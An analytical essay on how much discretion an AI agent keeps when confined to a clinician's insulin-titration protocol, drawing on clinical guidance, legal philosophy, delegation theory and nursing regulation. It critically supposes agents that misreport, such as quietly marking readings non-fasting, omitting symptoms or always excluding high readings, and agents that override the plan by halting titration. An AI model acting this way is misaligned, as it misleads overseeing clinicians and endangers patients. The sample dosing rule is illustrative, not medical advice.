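# Does Confining an AI Agent to a Clinician's Protocol Limit Its Discretion?

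## Goals, plans and discretion

A clinical protocol is a written plan that pairs recorded findings with actions, so that someone other than its author can use it to treat a patient. Doctors have long used protocols to pass routine decisions to nurses, pharmacists and patients at home. More recently, developers have built AI agents for the same job, which talk with a patient, gather readings and give out the next dose. Some of these agents are allowed to act on a patient only by carrying out a plan that a clinician wrote. It isn't obvious that this arrangement leaves all the medical decisions to the clinician and only their execution to the agent. Someone or something has to read the plan, apply it to cases its author may not have foreseen, and collect the information it requires, and each of those jobs might involve decisions.

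Discretion here means the room that an executor (whoever or whatever carries out the protocol) has to choose between actions while still complying with the protocol. A nurse who has to decide whether "a bit wobbly" counts as a symptom uses discretion, because either answer is compatible with the protocol. A nurse who misreads 161 as 116, and so leaves a dose unchanged, has instead made a deviation, which is a departure from what the protocol prescribes. A nurse who deliberately gives a different dose because they think the protocol is wrong for this patient has made an override.

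### Insulin and its vocabulary

Insulin treatment for type 2 diabetes is a good case for studying discretion, because the dose changes often and the published rules for changing it are short. Basal insulin is long-acting insulin, often injected once a day, that works between meals and overnight. In *Type 2 Diabetes*, a review for family doctors, Marrison, Bragg and Tran (2026) prefer it as the starting regimen for patients who need insulin. Clinicians judge the dose mainly by fasting glucose, the blood sugar level before the first food of the day, which American clinics measure in milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL). According to *Insulin pens and the digital ecosystem*, the ideal basal dose leaves glucose almost unchanged between bedtime and morning.

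Patients differ widely in how much insulin that takes, so clinicians start low and titrate, raising or lowering the dose in steps until the patient reaches the target. Marrison and colleagues allow a step as often as every two or three days. Nayak, Vakili and colleagues (2023) point out in *Use of Voice-Based Conversational Artificial Intelligence for Basal Insulin Prescription Management* that clinic visits typically come every three to six months. A doctor who adjusts the dose only at these visits will titrate very slowly, so some health systems have nurses and pharmacists adjust doses by protocol. A protocol that lets staff do this without a new order for each patient is called a standing order. A plan that a clinician sets up for one named patient is also a protocol, but not a standing order.

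The danger in raising the dose is hypoglycaemia, blood glucose that is too low. In *Glycemic Goals and Hypoglycemia*, the American Diabetes Association's Professional Practice Committee (2024) defines this as a level below 70 mg/dL and calls for immediate action below 54. The worst episodes can end in seizure, coma or death. The committee lists shakiness, irritability, confusion, a fast heartbeat, sweating and hunger as symptoms, and says the list is incomplete.

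### Goal, plan and step

A clinician who wants help with titration can delegate several quite different decisions, and one of them is which fasting glucose to aim for. The committee suggests 80 to 130 mg/dL before meals for many adults but accepts stricter or looser goals for individuals. Marrison and colleagues say doctors should weigh life expectancy, age, other illnesses and the risk of hypoglycaemia. A frail patient who lives alone may sensibly accept higher glucose in return for fewer lows. Choosing the goal is partly a judgement about what matters to the patient, which can't be made from morning readings alone.

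People who agree on the goal can still disagree about the plan for reaching it. *Intensifying Injectable Therapy in Type 2* (2024), a dosing chart from the American Diabetes Association's standards, gives 2 more units every three days as an example. *From guidelines to practice*, by Egyptian specialists, has the same goal of 80 to 130 but recommends adding 2 to 4 units, or 10 to 15%, once or twice a week. Somebody has to choose within those ranges. For a patient who turns out to need 20 more units, the slowest version of the Egyptian advice in units takes ten weeks and the fastest takes two and a half.

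A confined agent only carries out the clinician's plan. It gets the readings, finds the action that goes with them and passes the dose on to the patient. Evidence about AI systems that set goals or choose plans does not transfer to it. For instance, Murphy, Allshouse and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Action*, entered the records of 60 patients with diabetes in pregnancy into ChatGPT and asked for an insulin regimen. Its starting doses were on average 13.3 units a day higher than the clinicians'. ChatGPT was choosing the plan in that study, including the starting dose, which a confined agent never does.

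### A sample rule

The following rule is an illustration, kept short on purpose, and not medical advice:

> Every three days, take the mean of the last three fasting readings. If the mean is above 130 mg/dL, add 2 units to the daily basal dose. If it is from 80 to 130, hold the dose. After any reading below 70, or any symptoms of hypoglycaemia, subtract 4 units.

The goal is the range from 80 to 130. The plan is the rest of the wording, which sets the three-day interval, the averaging and the sizes of the steps. For example, a patient on 20 units has readings of 142, 138 and 149. The mean is 143, so the dose goes up to 22. The next three readings are 126, 118 and 131, with a mean of 125, so the dose stays at 22. The patient then has a morning reading of 66, and the dose drops to 18.

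Under the association's chart, a clinician first looks for the cause of hypoglycaemia and cuts the dose by 10 to 20% only if no clear reason turns up. For someone on 22 units, that is a cut of roughly 2 to 4 units, close to the sample rule. For someone on 60 units, it is 6 to 12, and the sample rule's cut looks small by comparison. An infographic on the same subject from the American Diabetes Association (2024) includes the reminder "Always use clinical judgment". Such guidance is meant for someone with medical training. The sample rule omits the search for a cause, so a patient who skipped dinner gets the same cut as one whose kidneys are failing.

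### Three ways to run it

A fixed program holds the rule as a few lines of code. The patient types in three numbers and ticks a box if they have symptoms, and the program does the arithmetic. It is deterministic, so the same recorded input always gives the same output. But the programmer cannot leave any case open. Readings of 74, 76 and 78 have a mean of 76, and the sample rule contains no action for a mean between 70 and 80. For readings of 65, 180 and 190, which have a mean of 145, one sentence of the rule adds 2 units and another subtracts 4. The code will do something in both cases, even if it only stops with an error, and the programmer chose what it does, knowingly or not.

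A language model is an AI system trained on text that reads and writes ordinary language. It would take in the rule as text, together with the patient's messages, and write back a dose. The patient can describe her symptoms in her own words instead of ticking a box. If she writes that she woke at four feeling sweaty and a bit off, but that it was a hot night, the dose will depend on whether the model classes this as hypoglycaemia. *Reinventing Clinical Dialogue* (Zhi, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of clinical agents, describes language models as probabilistic engines that often favour fluency over accuracy. Two runs on the same record may therefore give different doses. Developers can reduce that variation, but a consistent model can still exercise discretion. For example, a model that counts every sweaty night as a symptom is settling a point that the clinician left open, even though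 it does so the same way each time.

In a combined system, conversational software talks with the patient and turns the answers into entries in a record, and a fixed program computes the dose from those entries. Nayak and colleagues used this division in their trial at Stanford, where Amazon's Alexa handled the conversation. So did the makers of UpDoc, an insulin app cleared by the FDA (2025), the US regulator of drugs and medical devices. The conversational software cannot make up a dose, but it can still enter "no symptoms" after the sweaty night, and if the mean is high enough the program will then add 2 units. Zhi and colleagues describe a similar weakness in older dialogue systems built from separate modules, where a failure in one module carried through to the next.

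In all three versions, the rule permits only three moves (up 2, hold, down 4), so no single choice about how to apply it can shift the dose by more than 6 units. An unconfined agent has no such limit. The limit applies only to each step, however, so an executor that keeps choosing "add" where another would choose "hold" will have the dose 20 units higher after a month.

### Where discretion might come back

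The first possible source of discretion is interpretation. The sample rule's phrase "any symptoms of hypoglycaemia" leaves room for it, since even the specialists' list is open-ended. Other words, such as "or", affect the dose but leave an executor nothing to decide. *Association between weight/body mass index and insulin dose requirements in gestational diabetes* describes an antenatal clinic where women cut their insulin when fasting glucose is below 4.0 mmol/L (about 72 mg/dL) *with* symptoms. A woman at 65 mg/dL who feels fine has no instruction to cut her insulin under that rule, but would subtract 4 units under the sample rule. Both rules are clear on this point. Interpretation would count as a source of discretion if competent executors, given the same protocol and record, chose different actions and clinicians who reviewed the choices accepted both as compliant. If the reviewers called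 one of them a mistake, that would be evidence of deviation. Near-total agreement between executors, on records that include vague complaints, would be evidence against interpretation as a source of discretion.

Edge cases are situations that the protocol's author did not foresee or left unsettled. Anybody could find some of them, such as the mean of 76, by reading the rule closely. Others come from patients' lives. *Insulin pens and the digital ecosystem* gives the example of irregular late-night eating, which leaves mealtime insulin still active at bedtime and makes the fasting reading harder to interpret. The American Diabetes Association's committee warns that several common antibiotics can greatly strengthen the effect of sulfonylureas, a class of diabetes pill, and cause hypoglycaemia. It also mentions acute illness and religious fasting. The sample rule covers none of these. An executor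 can apply the rule literally anyway, improvise, or escalate, which means handing the case to a clinician instead of acting on it.

Logs would support this route if such cases turned up often and executors mostly resolved them on their own, and would weaken it if the cases were rare or executors reliably escalated them. Even reliable escalation would not fully settle the question, because somebody first has to notice that a case is unusual. That takes little judgement when the protocol lists the trigger in advance (two readings below 70 in one week, say, or a new prescription), but a lot when it does not.

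An agent may also have discretion in data collection, which is easy to overlook because it happens before anyone applies the rule. "Any shaking or sweating last night?" and "Everything all right?" may well get different answers from the same patient. Patients' reports can also be unreliable. The committee notes that some patients treat normal glucose as if it were low, some treat symptoms without checking, and some have lows that they do not feel. In Zhi and colleagues' mathematical formulation, the patient's true state is hidden, the answers are noisy observations of it, and the agent's own actions, including its questions, affect what it observes next. A meter that sends its readings straight to the program removes most of the agent's discretion over glucose readings but leaves its discretion over symptoms intact. Recording 95 as 195 by mistake is an error, not discretion, even though it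 affects the dose just as much. A comparison would support the claim that data collection gives the agent discretion if the same patients ended up with different records, and so different doses, depending on who or what asked the questions. The claim would lose support if doses computed from an agent's record matched those computed from an independent record, such as the meter's memory plus a nurse's interview.

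A fourth possibility is that the protocol does confine the agent, and the discretion moves to whoever writes or configures it. Protocol writers make different choices. *Critical Decision Thresholds for Urgent Physician Notification of Point-of-Care Testing Results* compares the glucose levels at which 73 hospitals require staff to notify a physician urgently about an adult. The limit was below 54 mg/dL in 51 hospitals, exactly 54 in 15, and higher in 7. Of those 51, 18 had set it at 45 or lower. A nurse who saw a reading of 50 would call a physician in some of these hospitals and not in others, and the choice would not be hers in either case. With software, the manufacturer can also set parts of the protocol. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for UpDoc records an agreed plan under which the company may later change the default fasting range, the number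 of readings in the average and the definitions of symptoms.

If this relocation occurred, doses for otherwise similar patients would vary with the configuration, between clinics or software versions, but would hardly vary between executors using the same configuration. If executors still differed under a fixed configuration, relocation could not be the full explanation. If treating clinicians set every value for each patient and never used the defaults, the discretion would have stayed with them, as the arrangement was meant to ensure.

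## Arguments over whether a written plan can settle its own application

A clinician who gives an agent a titration plan is delegating a task, and researchers on software agents have theorized about what people hand over when they delegate. *Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture* (Castelfranchi, 1995) treated autonomy as a relation between an agent and whatever it is autonomous from, such as its surroundings or other agents. It divided autonomy from other agents into two kinds, executive and motivational. *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy* (Falcone and Castelfranchi) later used three levels. An agent with executive autonomy makes decisions only about executing a plan that somebody else has specified. An agent with planning autonomy gets a goal and works out its own plan, and one with goal autonomy can also have or find goals. The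 confined insulin agent is supposed to have only executive autonomy, so how far the protocol limits its discretion depends largely on how many decisions execution can involve.

In this theory a task is a pair, τ = (α, g), where α is an action and g is the state the action should bring about. Closed delegation specifies the action completely, while open delegation leaves part of it unspecified and sometimes gives only g. For example, "Add 2 units if the mean is above 130" is closed, and "get her fasting glucose below 130" is open. An instruction can also leave open when to act, as in "raise the dose when it seems right".

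The sample rule names its conditions, but the agent still has to determine whether they hold. Falcone and Castelfranchi concede in a footnote that an agent told "if q, do x" has some discretion, because it has to test for q by itself, and the test may be a complex action that needs its own plan. Finding out whether a patient has had "any symptoms of hypoglycaemia" is such a test. Falcone and Castelfranchi also claim more broadly that delegation to an autonomous agent always leaves some openness, because the agent has to monitor and adapt its own actions as it goes. That seems right for a nurse, a robot or software that holds a conversation, but it is hard to see how it applies to a few lines of code that average three numbers.

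Delegation can also fail because the helper is too helpful. In *Towards a theory of delegation for agent-based systems* (1998), Castelfranchi and Falcone argue that autonomy should be based on kinds and levels of delegation, and their later work adds a scale of help. If the plan calls for 22 units, a literal helper passes on 22. An over-helper also gives advice about supper. A critical helper pursues the same glucose result another way, say with 21 units and an evening walk. A hyper-critical helper drops the task to serve an interest the clinician overlooked, for instance by halting titration because the patient seems frail. In *Delegation-based conflicts between client and contractor* (2000), Falcone and Castelfranchi also include sub-help, where the helper provides less than the client delegated.

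Falcone and Castelfranchi don't regard initiative as a fault, since a good collaborator often knows things that the client does not. But they say that a more intelligent and autonomous agent is less passively obedient, and so more likely to do something the client did not expect. It may also upset other parts of the plan. For example, a clinician who later sees a steady dose in the chart may conclude that the insulin is working, when the agent had been holding it back.

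Even when a fixed program computes the dose, an agent that thought the increase was unwise might cause the program to compute a lower one by labeling one of the readings as non-fasting. This would look like ordinary data entry.

### One patient and three doses

Suppose a patient is on 20 units and her last three morning readings were 134, 138 and 121 mg/dL. While giving the third, she mentions that she felt a bit shaky yesterday. Under the sample rule, her next dose depends on what the executor does with the record.

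| Treatment of the record | Mean to compare with 130 | Next dose |
|---|---|---|
| Keep all three readings, disregard the shakiness | 131 | 22 units |
| Drop the 138 because she had eaten, disregard the shakiness | 127.5 | 20 units |
| Count the shakiness as hypoglycaemia | not needed | 16 units |

The figure of 16 depends on the cut cancelling the increase that a mean of 131 would otherwise bring. An executor that applied both sentences of the rule would add 2, subtract 4 and arrive at 18. The rule also calls for the last three *fasting* readings, so an executor that drops the 138 might include a reading from an earlier morning instead of averaging the remaining two. The mean would then be above 130 only if that earlier reading was above 135.

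Some of these choices don't always involve discretion. If she ate a bowl of cereal at six and used her meter at seven, the 138 was not a fasting reading, and keeping it would be a deviation. Dropping it would be a deviation if she had eaten nothing since supper. But if she ate a few grapes at two in the morning, it isn't clear whether they were the end of Tuesday's food or the start of Wednesday's.

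The shakiness is harder to judge. It is on the American Diabetes Association committee's list of symptoms, but people also get shaky from coffee or a fever. Competent nurses could read "symptoms of hypoglycaemia" in either of two ways. It could mean symptoms of the kind that hypoglycaemia causes, in which case she has one and the dose falls to 16. It could also mean symptoms that hypoglycaemia actually caused, in which case the executor needs evidence about yesterday, such as a meter reading from the time, which she may not have taken.

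The readings in this example are deliberately awkward, with a mean 1 mg/dL above the line. If each were 20 mg/dL higher, the mean would be 151, or 147.5 without the middle reading, and the dose would go up either way unless the shakiness counted. How often real patients' readings fall close to a boundary is an empirical question.

### Open texture

The clinician might try to prevent all this by writing the rule more carefully. H. L. A. Hart's chapter *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, from *The Concept of Law*, gives the best-known argument that careful writing can't prevent it entirely. A father who teaches his son by example to take off his hat in church leaves the boy wondering whether it matters which hand he uses or where he puts the hat. Stating the rule in general words reduces this uncertainty but, Hart argues, doesn't remove it, because somebody still has to recognise which cases fall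 under the rule. If a rule bans vehicles from a park, a motor car is plainly a vehicle, but roller skates share only some features with the plain cases. Hart calls this uncertainty at a rule's border "open texture".

Rules of interpretation reduce doubt about how to apply a plan, but they don't remove it, because they also use general words. The clinician could define "fasting" as eight hours without food. That settles whether eating grapes breaks the fast, but someone still has to decide whether cough syrup counts as food, or what to do about a patient who can't remember when she last ate.

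Hart traced the problem beyond language to rule-makers' aims, which are unsettled because they do not know every combination of facts that the future will bring. Whoever banned vehicles chose quiet over motor cars but had not considered whether to choose it over children's use of electric toy cars. When that question comes up, someone has to weigh the two interests, and this makes the original aim more definite. The clinician who wrote "any symptoms" wanted both fewer lows and lower glucose, but may never have considered how much high glucose to accept in order to avoid ignoring a doubtful symptom in someone whose readings are in the 130s. An executor who decides whether the shakiness counts therefore settles a small part of the clinician's aim as well as the meaning of a word.

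Hart describes how to remove discretion by freezing the meaning of a term, picking a few features and treating them as decisive in every case. A program does this when "symptom" means a ticked box and nothing else. The result is predictable, but the rule-maker has settled future cases without knowing what they contain. An executor therefore need not always have discretion despite open texture, but removing it leads to cases where the frozen rule gives a result that its author would not have wanted.

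Hart did not think that all rules were equally affected. Rules work well where one feature nearly always outweighs everything else, as killing does, or where people mainly need a fixed line and its exact position matters less, as with which side of the road to drive on. A glucose reading of 50 is close to the first type, since a clinician would ignore it in hardly any circumstances. The threshold of 130 is closer to the second, since little changes in a patient's body between 129 and 131, but titration needs a line somewhere.

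The legal philosopher Lon Fuller took a more radical position in his exchange with Hart, which *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer 2008) reconstructs. Fuller imagined patriots who want to mount a working military truck on a pedestal as a war memorial in a park that bans vehicles. The truck is plainly a vehicle in ordinary speech, but Fuller held that nobody could tell whether a rule applied without considering its purpose. If he was right, even "the mean is above 130" never settles a dose by itself. A patient's readings may average 170 for three days because she has flu, and may fall again when she recovers. The rule is meant to match insulin to her lasting need, and an increase now could work against that purpose.

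Fuller's example shows that a rule's words can lead to a foolish result, but it seems weaker as an argument that they lead to no result. The flu case is worrying because 170 is clearly above 130, so the sample rule calls for 2 more units.

### Why precise rules can still bind

*Rules and the Rule of Law* (Schauer, 1991) centres on the gap between what a rule indicates and what would be best. A rule, on this account, is a generalisation that people have entrenched. A minimum driving age of sixteen is meant to keep irresponsible drivers off the road, but it serves that purpose imperfectly, since some fifteen-year-olds would drive well and some adults drive badly. A decision-maker who decides every case by the purpose treats the age limit as a rule of thumb, while one who follows the limit even where it fits badly treats it as a rule. Schauer argues that people can do either, and that whoever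 designs a decision-making system can choose how rule-bound to make it.

His closest example to the confined agent is an officer enforcing a speed limit. She may determine how fast a car was going and write a ticket if the speed was above 55 miles an hour, but she may not decide which speed is unlawful or when to excuse a driver who exceeds it. An officer told only to "ensure safe driving" would have far more to decide. Similarly, an insulin agent may have to determine whether a reading was a fasting one, but this gives it no say over the figure of 130.

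Some American lawyers of the early twentieth century, the legal realists, doubted that rules could restrain a judge at all. The strongest version of their view was a psychological claim that judges focus on the people and their troubles, reach a result, and then find a rule to fit it. Schauer replies that judges often reach results they dislike because a rule requires it, and that each such case counts against the claim. A weaker version holds that American law contains so many conflicting precedents and canons that a judge can justify almost anything. Schauer largely accepts this about American law but notes that it might not be true of other systems. A four-sentence titration plan offers much less to choose from than American case law, although even the sample rule has two sentences that can conflict.

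He also warns against generalising from cases that reach a court, because people mostly litigate when both sides have a plausible argument. Philosophers' examples have the same bias. The truck on its pedestal and the patient with a mean of 131 were both picked for being difficult.

He also argues that following a rule presupposes a decision to follow it, which the rule cannot provide. But someone can decide once to apply the rule in the next 10,000 cases without reconsidering it each time. Software is a good way to enforce that decision, at least for the part of the task that the code performs.

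Schauer also distinguishes precision from constraint. He suggests measuring constraint by the proportion of cases in which a rule changes what the decision-maker would have done. "Do not eat bats" is precise but constrains very few people, while a vague rule such as "Be honorable" may constrain people heavily in a community that agrees about honour. By this measure, the sample rule heavily constrains an executor that would otherwise add 10 units, even if it still allows doses of 16, 20 and 22, but barely constrains one that would have chosen those doses anyway. Similarly, nurses who trained together might agree on what counts as a symptom even though the written rule is vague. Whether a language model shares their understanding would need to be tested.

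The choice between rules and discretion is therefore partly practical. Schneider (1992), in *Discretion and Rules*, grants that rules are inevitably incomplete and ambiguous, and that discretion can reduce the resulting harm. But discretion also weakens the advantages of rules and allows abuse. A clinician who writes "use your judgement about symptoms" gets some of the benefit and some of the drawbacks.

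### Gaps in contracts

Economists reached a similar view of incompleteness by studying contracts, and *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) applies their work to AI systems. A complete contract would specify the agent's reward for every action in every state of the world, and people can hardly ever write one. For example, a deal to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 looks complete, but it doesn't specify what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop.

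They give several reasons for the gaps, and most also apply to a titration plan. The drafters fail to think of some circumstances, such as a mean of 76. Thinking through and writing down every circumstance takes too much work, as it would if the plan had to list every drug that affects glucose. Some conditions are impossible to verify, such as whether someone felt shaky, which no meter measures. Sometimes the parties leave a gap on purpose because they expect to know more later, as when a protocol sends unusual cases to the clinician.

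Human agents cope with the gaps partly because a contract includes implied terms. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a robot that learns to carry boxes across an empty room. When a vase appears in its path, the robot knocks it over because it is rewarded only for moving boxes. A person working under the same terms would walk around the vase. Her contract doesn't mention vases, but she knows that courts and employers would blame her for breaking it, and that she would blame herself. They conjecture that any robust way of aligning AI systems will need some access to such outside norms. They don't think designers can simply write the norms in, because norms vary with the situation. For example, breaking the vase wouldn't matter if the boxes held equipment that trauma patients urgently needed.

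This argument complicates the case for confinement. Suppose the patient adds that she has an operation tomorrow and may not eat from midnight. A fixed program that accepts three numbers and a tick for symptoms will still add 2 units if the mean is high enough. A nurse would telephone the clinician, although the sample rule does not tell her to. To supply this implied term, she has to notice that the case is unusual. An executor with no discretion would follow the rule anyway, as the robot does when it breaks the vase. A language model may be better placed than the robot to notice, since it has at least read a great deal about what people expect of one another, but that knowledge also lets it depart from the plan.

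The analogy with contracts is weak in one respect, because Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield are mainly concerned with agents that pursue a reward and exploit gaps to get it. In their example, a program rewarded for points in a boat-racing game went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race. An executor that only looks up the action for a record isn't pursuing a score. But if its developers had trained it on how many patients reach their target, it could easily score well by choosing what to record.

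They also borrow from economics a distinction between formal authority, the right to put one's choice into effect, and real authority, the capacity to do so in practice. The clinician has formal authority over the insulin plan and can change it at any time, but sees only the record. If the agent left the shakiness out of the record, the clinician has no reason to step in, and some of the real authority has passed to the agent without anyone intending it.

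### The designers' share

Software designers may also hold some of that authority. In *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, Bovens and Zouridis (2002) traced how discretion changed in two areas of Dutch government as computers took over. Officials who awarded student grants once judged every applicant individually. The head of the department, for example, saw a student arrive by car and decided that anyone who could afford a car could pay for their own education. By the early 1980s, officials mostly just accepted or rejected the computer's proposals. After a new law in 1986, clerks typed in the students' forms and the computer determined the result.

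Traffic fines changed more abruptly. Until 1990, a police officer could let a speeding driver off with a warning, and a prosecutor could reduce the fine if a road sign had been missing. Under the new system, a camera photographed the number plate and a computer sent out a fixed fine regardless of the circumstances.

Bovens and Zouridis argue that discretion passed to the system designers, legal policy staff and IT experts who turned legislation into algorithms, because those people decide which definitions to use and what a vague term will mean. The designers of the student system, for example, translated the rules on travel expenses in a way that an administrative court did not accept, which shows that the translation involved a real choice. One advantage of moving that choice to designers is that a court can examine a written algorithm, and a correction then applies to everyone. When a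 caseworker misjudges applicants one at a time, a court may have nothing comparable to examine.

Whoever programs the sample rule has to make similar choices, such as whether to replace a rejected reading with an earlier one. The programmer's decisions affect every patient who uses the software, whereas a nurse's affect only her own patients.

It is less certain how far the Dutch findings apply to an insulin agent. Bovens and Zouridis restrict their claim to large agencies that process thousands of cases under a legal framework, and leave open whether nursing, teaching and policing would change in the same way. They expect automation to be easiest where the law has an if/then structure, which a titration plan has. But someone has to ask about symptoms, whereas a camera can measure speed by itself.

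*Automated Discretion*, the 2020 follow-up by Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, discusses this further. While clerks still entered the data, they kept some discretion over how to interpret a form and what to type, and they could manipulate the entries to get the outcome they wanted. The paper also cites a 2007 study by Jorna and Wagenaar, which found that operational staff in automated agencies still had room to interpret. On that evidence, automation had concealed the discretion rather than moved it. Computers alone decided 77% of Dutch child benefit cases in 2014 and about 90% of some 11 million annual tax returns. Officials handled the rest, including possible frauds and child benefit cases with too little data.

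An agent that interviews patients is in much the same position as those clerks, but it has more influence because it steers the conversation and composes the entry itself, whereas a clerk typed in answers that a student had written on a form. So the designers' discretion probably adds to the agent's rather than replacing it, unless the designers also control how the agent asks its questions and records the answers.

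### Reachable actions

A little notation makes it easier to see which choices remain with whom. It is an illustration, and none of the authors above uses it. Let s be the patient's true state over the three days, including her glucose, what she ate, how she felt and why. The executor never has s itself, only a record of it. Let X(s) be the set of records that a compliant executor could enter when the true state is s, and let P be the protocol, which assigns an action to each record. The reachable actions are then

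R(s) = {P(x) : x in X(s)}.

The agent has no discretion over the dose only if R(s), the set of doses the protocol allows, has one member. For the shaky patient who ate grapes in the night, R(s) contains doses of 16, 20 and 22 units if a cut cancels any increase and the program averages whatever readings remain. Misreading 138 as 183 does not add a dose to the set, because an agent following the protocol could not enter a dose based on that error. A model that consistently chooses the same dose does not make the set smaller, because the protocol equally allowed it to choose the others.

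X(s) can have several members when R(s) has just one. For example, suppose a patient on 20 units has readings of 150, 155 and 160 and no symptoms, but may have eaten a snack before one of the readings. Whether or not the executor drops that reading, the mean stays above 150 and the dose goes to 22. The executor's choice affects the record but not the dose. Because a clinician might later rely on that record, a single reachable dose doesn't prove that the executor had no discretion at all.

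In the formula, P gives exactly one action for each record. The written sample rule does not, because it has a gap and conflicting sentences, so several programs would be faithful to its text. An executor that reads the text directly has to choose among these programs as well as among records, so its reachable set is larger. Once a programmer has fixed P, only the choice of record is left. Designers can narrow that choice too, by connecting the meter to the program or by fixing the wording of the questions. They could in principle reduce X(s) to one record for every patient, but they would then be freezing meanings in the way Hart warned about.

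Even an executor that can reach several doses at every step can raise the dose only so far. In 56 days there are 18 complete three-day intervals, and each can add at most 2 units, so the dose can rise by no more than 36. A patient who starts on 20 units could reach 56 at most. If the clinician also caps the dose at 40, the largest possible rise is 20. As long as a program computes the dose and enforces the interval, these limits hold even if the executor enters false readings every time. A compliant executor would usually stop well short of them, because the patient's glucose should fall as the insulin rises, and after a while no accurate record would have a mean above 130.

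The limit is loose, though. A rise from 20 to 56 units nearly triples the dose, and someone who needed 24 would be in danger long before reaching 56. The sample rule offers less protection against lowering the dose too far. Five cuts of 4 units would take her from 20 to nothing, and its wording does not require a wait until the third day before cutting.

### Weak and strong discretion

The law professor Ronald Dworkin distinguished between senses of discretion in a way that helps in judging how much this matters. In *The Model of Rules* (Dworkin, 1967), a sergeant whose lieutenant orders him to take his five most experienced men on patrol has discretion in a weak sense, because applying the order's standard takes judgement. If the lieutenant had told him to take any five men, he would have had discretion in the strong sense, because no standard from above would control his choice. People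 could still criticise him for choosing stupidly, but not for disobeying. In a second weak sense, an official has discretion when his decision is final because nobody has the authority to review it.

By these definitions, the executor uses weak discretion in deciding about the shakiness, because the clinician has supplied a standard, "any symptoms of hypoglycaemia", and a reviewer could tell the executor it had applied that standard badly. The same is true of the grapes. If nobody may correct the entry before the patient injects, the executor also has discretion in the second weak sense. This lack of correction might matter more than the vague wording, and a clinic can change it without rewriting the rule.

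The gap at a mean of 76 is harder to resolve. Hart would say that whoever decides has to make a fresh choice. Dworkin denied that judges have strong discretion even when no rule covers the case, because the law's wider principles still bind them. Medicine has wider standards too, and a nurse who sees a mean of 76 is still bound by her training and her profession's norms. Whether those standards bind an AI agent depends on its instructions. If the clinician has told it to do only what the plan authorises, it may not improvise from general medical knowledge, and the compliant course is to escalate.

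None of the arguments implies that the agent has a right to choose goals. Open texture, untested conditions and incomplete contracts all leave the clinician's range of 80 to 130 and step sizes unchanged. So if discretion "returns" to a confined agent, it is mostly weak discretion over the record. The agent comes closest to choosing a goal when it is consistently biased. Suppose it always finds some reason to distrust the highest of every three readings. Readings of 120, 128 and 160 average 136, so the dose should rise, but without the 160 they average 124 and the dose stays the same. Over several months, this patient would be living with a looser goal than the one her clinician set. A reviewer who checked the entries one by one might accept every exclusion, and would have to look at many of them together to see that the agent always excluded the highest reading.

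## Standing orders in law and in practice

Nurses carried out doctors' written plans long before software did, and American regulators have had to determine how much nurses may decide for themselves when doing so. These rules apply to licensed staff, not AI agents, but they address the same problem of how to delegate carrying out a plan without delegating the medical decisions.

### What regulators try to fix

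Hospitals that take part in Medicare, the US public insurance scheme for older people, must meet federal conditions, including one on standing orders, 42 CFR 482.24(c)(3). In an October 2008 memo, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency in charge, required the responsible practitioner to sign a standing order in the patient's record, but said that the timing of this paperwork should not delay emergency treatment. The present requirements date from a final rule in the Federal Register (2012).

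Under that rule, the medical staff and the hospital's nursing and pharmacy leaders must approve each standing order and review it regularly. The order must be consistent with nationally recognised, evidence-based guidelines. A practitioner responsible for the patient must also promptly date, time and authenticate the order in the patient's record. None of these requirements makes the hospital word the order precisely. A hospital could approve a plan containing "any symptoms of hypoglycaemia" and review it every year without anyone deciding whether shakiness after three coffees counts.

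Federal inspectors expect a standing order to contain specific criteria for when a nurse may start it, such as a diagnosis or a clinical situation. The Arkansas State Board of Nursing sets the same requirement in *Role of the Licensed Nurse in Nurse Driven Standing Orders*, and adds that a nurse who orders a drug under a standing order is not prescribing. The responsible doctor can cancel the order afterwards or refuse to sign it. But by then the patient may have had the drug, so nobody corrects the nurse's reading of the criteria before it takes effect. CMS revised large parts of its inspectors' manual in *Technical Corrections to the State Operations Manual (SOM) Appendix A* (2026), but its list of changes does not include the guidance on standing orders.

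State boards decide what nurses may do under their licences, and their rules on judgement differ, at least in wording. The Texas Medical Board's *Scope of Standing Delegation Orders* limits these orders to acts that need no independent medical judgement. The Texas Board of Nursing's *Position Statements* apply the same limit to nurses, but the board also lets a nurse select tasks within the scope of the order, including giving a drug, and calls this selection "a nursing decision". In a summary of its position, the board holds nurses accountable for ensuring that the order does not require them to use medical judgement. This is an odd duty to give someone who is only meant to carry out orders, because recognising where medical judgement begins takes some medical understanding.

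Texas also lets staff with more training work under looser plans. Its medical rules use "protocol" for a document that covers physician assistants and nurses with advanced licences, and this document need not describe the exact steps they take. Other nurses work under standing orders, which must state the conditions for acting. A standing order for patients whom no doctor has examined yet should also describe any special circumstances in which the nurse must contact a doctor at once. The nursing board accepts the name "insulin protocol" for a standing order of this kind, as long as the order meets the stricter requirements.

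The Massachusetts nursing board is more precise. Its ruling *Accepting, Verifying, Transcribing and Implementing Prescriber Orders* (2020) prohibits standing orders that let a nurse change the order once she has started it, or choose from a menu of drugs, dosing instructions or actions. The sample rule's "add 2 units" would be allowed. The Egyptian insulin advice, "Add 2 to 4 units, once or twice a week", looks much more like a menu, although the board deals with range orders under a separate heading.

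The Oregon Board of Nursing's *Scope of Practice Standards for RN Protocol Utilization* requires a registered nurse to make "an independent clinical judgment" on whether to use a protocol for each client, which seems at first to be what Texas forbids. The nurse must refuse if she judges the order unsafe or inappropriate, even when the client meets every written criterion. But once she has decided that the protocol fits, she may assign a practical nurse or an unlicensed assistant to carry it out.

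The rules in the two states are probably more alike than their wording suggests. Texas bars nurses from deciding which treatment a patient needs, while Oregon requires them to check whether a treatment someone else chose suits the patient. Texas nurses have a similar duty. The Texas Board of Nursing holds that a nurse's duty to promote a safe environment for patients supersedes a physician's order, and cites *Lunsford v. Board of Nurse Examiners* (1983), in which a state appeals court upheld the principle. A nurse who raised a patient's insulin dose the day before an operation could not defend herself just by citing the sample rule.

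So these rules take away the executor's choice of treatment but allow, or even require, the executor to judge whether the plan fits. An AI agent confined to a clinician's plan is most like the unlicensed assistant in Oregon, who carries out an order after a nurse has approved its use. With an insulin agent, someone would still have to give that approval, and once at the start might not be enough, because titration goes on for weeks and the patient may fall ill or begin a new drug during that time.

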